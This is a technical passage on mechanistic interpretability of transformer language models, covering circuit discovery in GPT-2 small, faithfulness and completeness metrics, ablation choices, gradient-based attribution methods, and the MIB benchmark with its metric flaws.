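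The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The researchers separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one or both signals. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when the name signal was reversed, to −0.99 when the position signal was reversed, and to −3.16 when both were. With both reversed, the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had originally favored "Mary".

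For the S-inhibition heads, the value branch mattered most. Two of the heads feeding it are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Patching into the induction heads' keys then identified two previous-token heads. This is the K-composition described earlier, except that the induction heads' output here indicates a position instead of predicting the next word. Three other heads, with less clear attention patterns, act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the researchers grouped them with the duplicate-token and induction heads.

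| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Main receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Token after first "John" → first "John" | Induction heads' keys |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" → first "John" | S-inhibition heads' values |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" → token after first "John" | S-inhibition heads' values |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token → second "John" | Name movers' queries |
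| Name mover | 3 | Last token → "Mary" | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token → "Mary" | Logits, with opposite sign |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token → varies | Logits, mostly when name movers are missing |

The circuit of these 26 heads excludes the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore lacks some necessary computation.

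The account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the mean logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model gave "John" the higher logit 23 percent of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

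### Faithfulness and completeness

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit. They replaced its output with its average over the prompts that had three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C remains. The gap between them was 0.46, so the circuit kept

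F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87 percent

A circuit can score well on this measure even if it omits a redundant route that the model also uses. The researchers therefore required the circuit to respond to damage as the model does. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they defined

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with K also ablated. This was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that deliberately built sets with a high score reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit thus passed the easier tests of completeness and failed the hardest.

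They also tested minimality, which means that the circuit should contain no unnecessary heads. For every head v, they looked for a set K such that adding v to the ablated heads made a difference:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference for some set K. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three less clear heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, but random sets K were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

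Later work usually subtracts the score of a fully ablated model. In the version used by *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), with m for the output measure and ∅ for the model with everything ablated, the two scores are

faithfulness = E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = E[m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should reduce the model's score to that of the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.9, the model without the circuit 1.1 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2. This completeness score corresponds to the earlier criterion with K equal to the whole circuit. It covers only that set, so it would not detect the indirect-object circuit's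 failures on smaller sets.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, so it is not the percentage of the mechanism that has been found. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The parts left out of the first circuit evidently lowered the logit difference in the full model.

### Testing whole sets of paths

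Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended path patching from single edges to any set of complete paths from the input to the output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the example with A and B, this gives

output = A(x₁) + B(A(x₂))

where x₁ feeds the direct path and x₂ feeds the path through B. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. Those paths get the original prompt and all others get the contrasting prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. The score is

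proportion explained = 1 − (average change in the output) / (average change when every path gets the contrasting prompt)

In the example, changing every path moves the output from 1 to 0. Keeping only the direct path gives 2, which is also a change of 1, so this hypothesis explains 0 percent. Keeping only the path through B gives −1, which is a change of 2, so that hypothesis scores −100 percent.

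Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In that account, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come through a previous-token head. These paths explained only 28.2 percent of the effect that the two induction heads had on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6 percent. Allowing the heads to match several recent tokens instead of one brought it to 55.2 percent.

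To find what was still missing, they examined the individual words on which the patched model did worse. One of the induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier words that often recur, regardless of the word before them. Including the paths for this second behaviour raised the score to 73.5 percent. The standard account was right about one mechanism but left out much of what the same heads do on ordinary text.

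A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient to reproduce the output, but the list may still be incomplete. If five identical parts decide an output by majority vote, any three of them reproduce it exactly, so a list of three scores 100 percent with two parts missing.

### Longer routes and cheaper searches

Researchers who don't know which paths matter need a way to search for them. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the backward search used for the indirect-object task. The search starts with the logits as receiver and tests every head as a sender. Heads whose effects differ from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations become the next receivers, and the process repeats. The computation required grows quickly with the number of heads.

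Accelerated Path Patching prunes heads using two scores, then runs path patching only on the heads that either score retains. One score uses the size of a head's weights and activations. The other multiplies the weights by the difference between the activations on the original and contrasting prompts, which gives higher scores to heads that respond to what differs between the prompts. On five tasks and four models with up to seven billion parameters, pruning removed 56 percent of the heads on average and cut the running time by 60 to 93 percent.

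The accelerated search does not always find the same circuit as full path patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, full path patching found 21 heads that restored 97 percent of the logit difference. The accelerated search found 18 of those heads and one other, and these 19 restored only 82 percent. Across all models and tasks, it recovered between 34 and 88 percent of the heads in the full search's circuits. Both searches excluded MLP blocks. Gradient estimates can also reduce the number of runs.

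Following routes through several components requires some treatment of the MLP blocks, because patching one route into a block affects every other route through it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, split a block's response to two inputs into separate responses plus a compensation term:

mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

For the earlier neuron with inputs 3 and −2, this gives 1 = 3 + 0 − 2. The split is exact, but the −2 belongs to neither route.

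Researchers searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on texts that call for a skill such as induction, and on altered texts that do not. They kept the multi-step paths that appeared only when the text called for the skill. After they deleted the several hundred paths of a skill, only 0 to 8 percent of predictions stayed the same, compared with 18 to 30 percent after they deleted 500 random paths. Deleting one skill's paths also disrupted predictions that depended on the other skills. This fits the idea that complex skills build on simple ones, but it would also happen if the paths were important for predictions in general.

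Comparing the paths gives more specific support. An induction mechanism should contain the previous-token paths, and 74 percent of the edges in the induction paths also appeared in the previous-token paths. Only 13 percent of the edges in the paths for a number-comparison task appeared in the induction paths. The computation needed for the search grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of components. The experiments covered only GPT-2 small.

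### The choice of replacement value

The output that an ablation substitutes determines what information the model loses.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Later components may rely on its usual average as a constant, so this can disrupt computations unrelated to the task.
- Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts. It removes what varies between them and keeps what they share.
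- Resampled ablation uses the value from another prompt. It also keeps what the prompts share, but it brings in details of the other prompt, such as a wrong name.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage on the task.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement values can matter. GPT-2 small continues prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1 percent of the time. Replacing the outputs of all heads with values from a prompt containing a different number changed which numbers the model predicted but left this rate unchanged. Replacing them with values from a prompt corrupted by random noise lowered the rate to 26.9 percent. The noise had also removed the information that a number belonged there, which the two ordinary prompts shared.

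*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two reasons why a replacement can do harm. It may delete information the model needs, or it may insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the first measures how much the model needs the component. To minimise the second, the method chooses

a* = the constant a that minimises E[loss(model with the component set to a, original model)]

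The constant used in optimal ablation does no more damage on average than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation must therefore come from spoofing, in which the replacement values mislead the rest of the model. For the median component on the indirect-object task, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that under resampled ablation, so most of the damage measured by those three methods came from spoofing.

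There is no formula for the constant, so researchers must fit it for each component and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, initializes the constant at the mean and adjusts it with up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Even the best constant may pass somewhat misleading information to the rest of the model.

Another way to limit spoofing is to replace a component's value with its value on a matched contrasting prompt that keeps most of the words. The resulting ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. But this method requires a suitable match for every prompt, and the matched prompt may contain useful information about the original.

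Mean ablation is also a lenient test of a circuit. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces an activation with its values on other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis being tested. If a component is supposed to detect only whether a number is even, its value from any other even number should work as well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that one of the conditions in causal scrubbing was, on its own, much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

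### How far the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit while keeping the circuit fixed.

The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. The circuit specifies particular edges, but the 87 percent figure comes from ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including some that the circuit does not contain, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, the circuit recovered close to 150 percent of the full model's logit difference, according to their online summary, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The extra connections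 must therefore have been lowering the difference on balance, and the circuit matches the model less well when only its specified edges are left intact.

| Change to the test of the indirect-object circuit | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Higher, close to 150 percent |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
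| Compute the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Higher |

The last row concerns only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100 percent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. On real prompts the percentages varied far more, with some above 10,000 percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100 percent while matching the model on few individual prompts.

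In another circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, accuracy fell to zero when resampled values replaced means in the ablation. The resampled values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model toward a wrong answer. Ablating the whole model with means left accuracy at about a third, the level of random guessing. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find the full circuit, so this result does not refute its conclusion.

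Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same on every prompt. The correct circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which deletes the information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps and ran every search on edges, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation over similar sentences to study only which name it outputs.

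Makou and colleagues also found a large gap between testing nodes and testing edges, but in the other direction. They extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using rare or common words as input. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing connections of the circuit's nodes than when they kept only the selected edges. The circuits for rare and common words contained different edges, but each also worked on the other kind of word. Repeated searches on the same kind of word also gave different circuits. Different circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

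### From edges to weight matrices

An effect along an edge indicates which weight matrices communicate. For the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query, these are the first head's output matrix and the second head's query matrix. If r is the weighted average of values that the S-inhibition head forms, the part of the query that comes from it is

W_Q W_O r

apart from normalisation and anything the MLP blocks between them add. Because path patching treats the query, key and value inputs separately, it can distinguish this connection from one that uses the name mover's key or value matrix.

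Path patching replaces a head's whole output at once, so it does not show which directions within the head's weight matrices carry the signal. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices has 49,152 entries, and a head's output can vary in 64 dimensions. The name signal and the position signal both travel from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, so patching that connection changes both. The specially built prompts separated the effects of the two signals but did not identify the directions that carry them.

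Like any finding about activations, the result also holds only for the prompts tested, and establishing what the matrices do in general requires examining the weights. *Interpretability in the Wild* ran a copying test on the name movers and negative name movers but did little other analysis of the weights. The researchers list several checks they omitted for lack of time, including whether the query and key matrices of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens, and whether the value and output matrices of those heads copy positions.

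## Fast estimates of these effects and their benchmark scores

Activation patching takes a forward pass for every part and every prompt pair, so it requires too much compute for the finer parts of larger models. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. With a limit of one week per method, *MIB* could run exact patching of every edge only on its two smallest models.

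### The search over edges

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole network and works backward from the output. For each edge, it substitutes the value from the contrasting prompt and computes the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge for the rest of the search.

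On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it measured performance by logit difference, because removing them looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. The results also depended on the choice of contrasting prompts and, in one case, on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. Order can matter because the algorithm tests each edge on a network without the edges it has already removed.

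ACDC tests each edge only once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, reaching tens of thousands for GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) overstate this growth in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes.

### One gradient for every part

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, derives it by treating the model as locally linear. Let m(a) be the output measure when one activation has the value a, and let a′ be its value on the contrasting prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

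m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The effect of patching is m(a) − m(a′), so the estimate is

score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the output measure changes with each entry of the activation. The two forward passes give a and a′ for every part of the model, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. For a prompt of 100 tokens, exact patching takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation.

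Syed and colleagues applied the same estimate to edges. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂x_v

where x_v is the input that v reads. The gradient covers only changes that reach the output through v, just as path patching changes only what v receives.

KL divergence from the original model cannot serve as the output measure here. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero and every part would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference.

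### A node's score is the sum of its edges' scores

Because every later component reads a running total, a small change in a_u changes each later input x_v by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

∂m/∂a_u = Σ_v ∂m/∂x_v

where v runs over everything that reads u's output, including the final stream. Multiplying both sides by (a_u − a′_u) gives

score(u) = Σ_v score(u → v)

This holds exactly for the estimates, even when the estimates themselves are inaccurate.

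In the earlier example, A writes 2, B reads it and writes −1, and the output is their sum. The gradient is 1 for the edge from A to the output and −0.5 for the edge from A to B. Both values of a′ are 0, so the edge scores are 2 and −1, and A's node score is 1. If B instead wrote −1.98, the edge scores would be 2 and −1.98, and A's node score would be 0.02. A would then rank near the bottom of the nodes, although both of its edges would rank near the top of the edges by absolute score.

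The sum works only with signed scores. In the first example, the absolute values of the edge scores add up to 3, not 1. Nanda points out that the scores of all heads in one layer add up to the score of that attention layer, but adding scores from different layers can again count one route twice.

### How close the estimates are

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The estimates were good for the outputs of single heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and because of the normalisation step, a change's size must be judged relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the entire stream is therefore a large change, as is replacing an early block's output when little else has been added to the stream.

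Syed and colleagues found a weaker match for edges when they tested a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The R² between the estimates and the exact effects was only 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice as large. For the edges with the largest errors, the output measure changed quickly at first as the researchers moved the activation toward its contrasting value, then leveled off. The gradient is taken at the starting point, so it doesn't capture the leveling off.

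Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although those circuits may contain errors. A ranking can be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. On the Python task, using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked best.

*AtP* recommends a similar check, patching the highest-ranked parts exactly to expose any whose estimates were too high. Important parts with low estimates are harder to find, because no one would think to test them. To limit the risk of missing them, the researchers patched random subsets of the remaining parts. If subsets that contain a given neuron have about the same average effect as subsets that don't, its effect is probably small. With enough subsets, this gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect that the ranking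 missed.

### Saturation and cancellation

One reason for falsely low estimates is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of the attention score, apart from a constant shift. Suppose that the attention score is 8 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one:

| | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| At a score of 8 | 0.9997 |
| At a score of 0 | 0.5 |
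| Actual fall | 0.4997 |
| Fall predicted from the gradient at 8 | 0.0027 |

The curve is almost flat at 8, so the estimate is nearly 200 times too small. The correction in *AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query at position i, the score becomes

score = Σ_j (A_ij − A′_ij) · ∂m/∂A_ij

where A′ is the attention pattern that results from the contrasting query and the original keys. Doing this for every query and key costs less than two further forward passes.

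When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can also cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a neuron raises the output measure by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If a method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

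The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. This breaks the cancellation whenever the dropped layer carries one of the opposing effects. The final score averages the absolute values of the results:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ_l |score with layer l dropped|

where L is the number of layers. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three neurons whose estimates had been far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes.

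AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on others.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients handles curved functions by averaging the gradient at several points between the contrasting prompt and the original. In the saturation example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points between 0 and 8 (1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8) is 0.0375. Multiplying this by the change of 8 predicts a fall of 0.30. The actual fall is 0.50, and the single gradient predicts 0.0027. Using more points would bring the estimate closer to the actual fall.

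Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG. Its usual version mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in varying proportions and lets the model compute everything else from each mixture:

score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · (1/Z) Σ_z ∂m/∂x_v, with the gradient taken at embeddings e′ + (z/Z)(e − e′)

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and contrasting prompts, and Z is the number of mixtures, usually five. Another version mixes the activations at each layer separately. It follows each activation more directly, but the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers.

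The usual version multiplies the average gradient by the whole difference between a′ and a. For activations inside the model, this is not a true integral, because they depend nonlinearly on the embeddings and so don't move in a straight line from a′ to a. Arora and colleagues note that the correct version, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation over that step. In their tests, the two versions gave nearly the same average result.

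### Freezing the nonlinear functions

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass. It treats part of each nonlinear function as a constant, so that a component's credit divides among its inputs without any being lost. In the form that Arora and colleagues tested, it follows four rules:

- In a normalisation step, the scale stays fixed.
- In an attention head, the attention pattern stays fixed, so credit passes only through the values.
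- In a neuron that computes x · Φ(x), where Φ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, Φ(x) stays fixed.
- In an MLP block that multiplies two quantities, each gets half the credit.

For a neuron with an input of 1, Φ(x) is 0.841, so the output is also 0.841. The ordinary gradient is 1.083, which would credit the input with more than the neuron's output. RelP uses 0.841 instead, so the credit matches the output.

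RelP holds the attention pattern fixed, so it gives no credit for effects that work by changing where a head attends. On the indirect-object task, it therefore leaves out the S-inhibition heads' main path, which runs through the name movers' queries. AttnLRP, a related method, passes credit through queries and keys, dividing it equally between them. GIM, another related method, flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that saturated attention still has a usable gradient.

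### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on the same prompts and models. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits by scoring nodes or edges. The other tests how well they find the directions in a hidden vector that hold a given concept.

The circuit track uses four tasks: the indirect-object task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Not every model can do every task, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task, counting each operation and difficulty level separately.

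The benchmark turns each method's scores into circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. Everything outside a circuit gets its value from a matched contrasting prompt. Let f(k) be the faithfulness score of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. The two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits produce a larger logit difference, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits match the full model more closely. The two measures can disagree. If f were 0.5 for all circuits with up to half the edges and 1.5 for all larger ones, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

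The circuits also differ. For CPR, *MIB* ranks parts by signed score, which leaves out those that lower the logit difference. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute size. The results for the indirect-object task include a method that learns which edges to keep, called uniform gradient sampling:

| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
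| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG performed best of these methods on average across the benchmark. In Qwen, edge attribution patching with a single gradient did no better than chance on CPR but much better than chance on CMD, so the absolute sizes of its scores were evidently informative even though their signed ranking was not.

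Exact patching scored highest in GPT-2 small but below EAP-IG in Qwen, possibly in part because the researchers ran it on fewer examples to save compute. It also measures the effect of removing one edge while all the others work normally. The benchmark removes most edges at once, so exact single-edge effects can be a poor guide to which edges work together.

Edge attribution patching did better with values from contrasting prompts than with means or optimal constants. The benchmark also uses contrasting prompts to test the circuits, so this result does not show that they are better in general.

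Arora and colleagues later tuned and reran the gradient methods on whole attention heads and MLP blocks. These are average CPR scores on the validation prompts over the twelve combinations:

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 5 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 10 | 1.30 |
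| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 30 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients, 1 random point | 1 | 1.31 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |

Five points were too few for nodes, but increasing the number from 10 to 30 did not improve the results. Expected gradients takes one gradient per prompt pair, at a random point between the two prompts. It did as well as using ten points for every pair, because averaging over many pairs covers the whole line between prompts.

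RelP scored 0.25 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, no better than chance. When Arora and colleagues let credit pass through queries and keys, the score rose to 1.41, which is consistent with attention patterns being important in that circuit. But the same change left Qwen's score at 0.25. RelP has been more successful at finding MLP neurons that affect the output.

The corrections in AtP* made little difference to CPR on this task. AtP* scored 0.80 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen, while the uncorrected version scored 0.77 and 0.83 respectively. Both versions rank parts by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so they keep parts that lower the logit difference, which reduces their CPR.

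### Matryoshka Attribution

The methods above score each part separately and then combine the highest-scoring parts into a circuit. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns the scores by testing many parts together. Each part H has one score, s_H, which starts at zero. A training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of parts to keep, between 1 and one less than the total.
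2. Draw a prompt pair.
3. Find the constant c for which the weights α_H = σ(s_H + c) add up to k, where σ is the sigmoid function.
4. Run the model with each part's output set to α_H times what it computes in this run plus (1 − α_H) times its value on the contrasting prompt.
5. Compute the loss, here the negative logit difference, and adjust all the scores by gradient descent.

The third step is a soft version of choosing the k highest scores. Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with a budget of 2 they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and the resulting scores rank the parts for circuits of any size.

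Earlier methods that learn a mask add a penalty for keeping too many parts. Each run is tuned to one circuit size, so covering all sizes takes many runs. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, this took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution and still gave lower scores. The masks from separate runs were almost nested anyway. On average, 90 or 97 percent of the parts in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one, depending on the method, so forcing circuits to nest seems to exclude little.

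The update also has an exact connection to attribution patching. The gradient of the loss with respect to one score is

∂loss/∂s_H = α_H (1 − α_H) (g_H − ḡ)

where g_H is the attribution patching score, computed for the loss in the partly patched run, and ḡ is a weighted average of these scores over all parts. Subtracting ḡ makes the parts compete for the budget. The factor α_H (1 − α_H) is largest for parts near the boundary between being kept and being replaced.

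In the first step all scores are zero, so every weight equals the same fraction t = k/N, where N is the number of parts. Averaged over random budgets, the first update by plain gradient descent is a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to half-patched runs. Later updates differ because the method has already begun to keep some parts and replace others, so a part's score depends on which other parts remain. Most of the improvement over expected gradients comes from these later updates. Without learning, the method had an average CPR of 1.33 on nodes, close to the 1.31 of expected gradients. It reached 2.06 with 500 training steps and 2.30 with 5,000.

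Unlike attribution patching, this method gives one ranking for a whole set of prompts, so it doesn't show which parts mattered on a particular prompt. The ranking can carry over to related tasks. In Llama, the same two attention heads ranked near the top for subtraction, addition and calculations with months.

### Nodes and edges on the leaderboard

In September 2026, the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6 on secret test prompts, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It beat the runner-up on every combination of task and model, by 46 to 343 percent.

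The advantage is much smaller for nodes. On the validation prompts, the average scores were:

| Type of method | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| Best earlier learned mask | 1.48 | 2.53 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 6.59 |

Selecting edges gives a method more freedom to raise the logit difference, because it can keep a head's helpful connections and drop the harmful ones, while a node circuit keeps them all. The original benchmark's counting rules also favor edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so even one component can exceed the limit for the smallest circuits. *MIB* therefore ran its node baselines on single neurons.

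On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the edge version scored 10.59, compared with 1.83 for the node version. This means that the edge version's circuits, averaged over all circuit sizes, had more than ten times the full model's logit difference, measured from the fully ablated baseline. These circuits may contain the edges that promote the right name, but they do not reproduce the model's computation.

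CMD is a curve's average distance from 1, which can't be smaller than the distance from 1 of the curve's average, its CPR. Any set of circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must therefore have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, while random circuits score around 0.75. The leading CPR score is thus evidence only that the method succeeds at raising the logit difference. The method might still find circuits that match the model if it were trained with a loss that rewards matching.

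### Flaws in the main metric

Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR, even though their own method scores highest on it. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. For example, a method would get a CPR of 2 if its circuits had a faithfulness of 0 with up to half the edges and 4 with more than half.

The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the score, even though small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand. Seven of the ten sizes contain 10 percent of the edges or fewer, but the area under the curve weights each interval by its width, so the interval from 50 to 100 percent gets half the total weight and the intervals up to 10 percent together get a tenth.

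This is also why random rankings score about 0.25. A random circuit with half the edges has a faithfulness near 0, while the circuit with all the edges is the full model and has a faithfulness of 1. A straight line between these two points gives an area of

½ × 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.25

A score of 0.25 therefore indicates no ability to find important parts.

Arora and colleagues propose a metric called compactness to reward small circuits. It uses the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, so no prompt can count for more than 1. It averages this share over the logarithm of the circuit's size, so the step from 0.1 to 1 percent has the same weight as the step from 10 to 100 percent.

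The methods rank differently under this metric. For nodes, Matryoshka Attribution and integrated gradients with ten points score almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.47. For edges, EAP-IG averages about 0.93 and Matryoshka Attribution 0.83, even though Matryoshka Attribution has a much higher CPR. Drawing small budgets more often when training Matryoshka Attribution closes most of this gap and lowers its edge CPR only from 6.59 to 6.29.

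## Interactions: when separate effects do not add up

If removing part A lowers the output measure by 1 and removing part B also lowers it by 1, removing both might lower it by 2, but it might also lower it by 1 or by 5. The interaction between two parts is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

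The interaction between two parts can't be calculated from their individual scores, because it requires a run with both parts removed. Testing every pair can still miss interactions among three or more parts. If three heads each write the same answer and one copy is sufficient, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three eliminates the answer.

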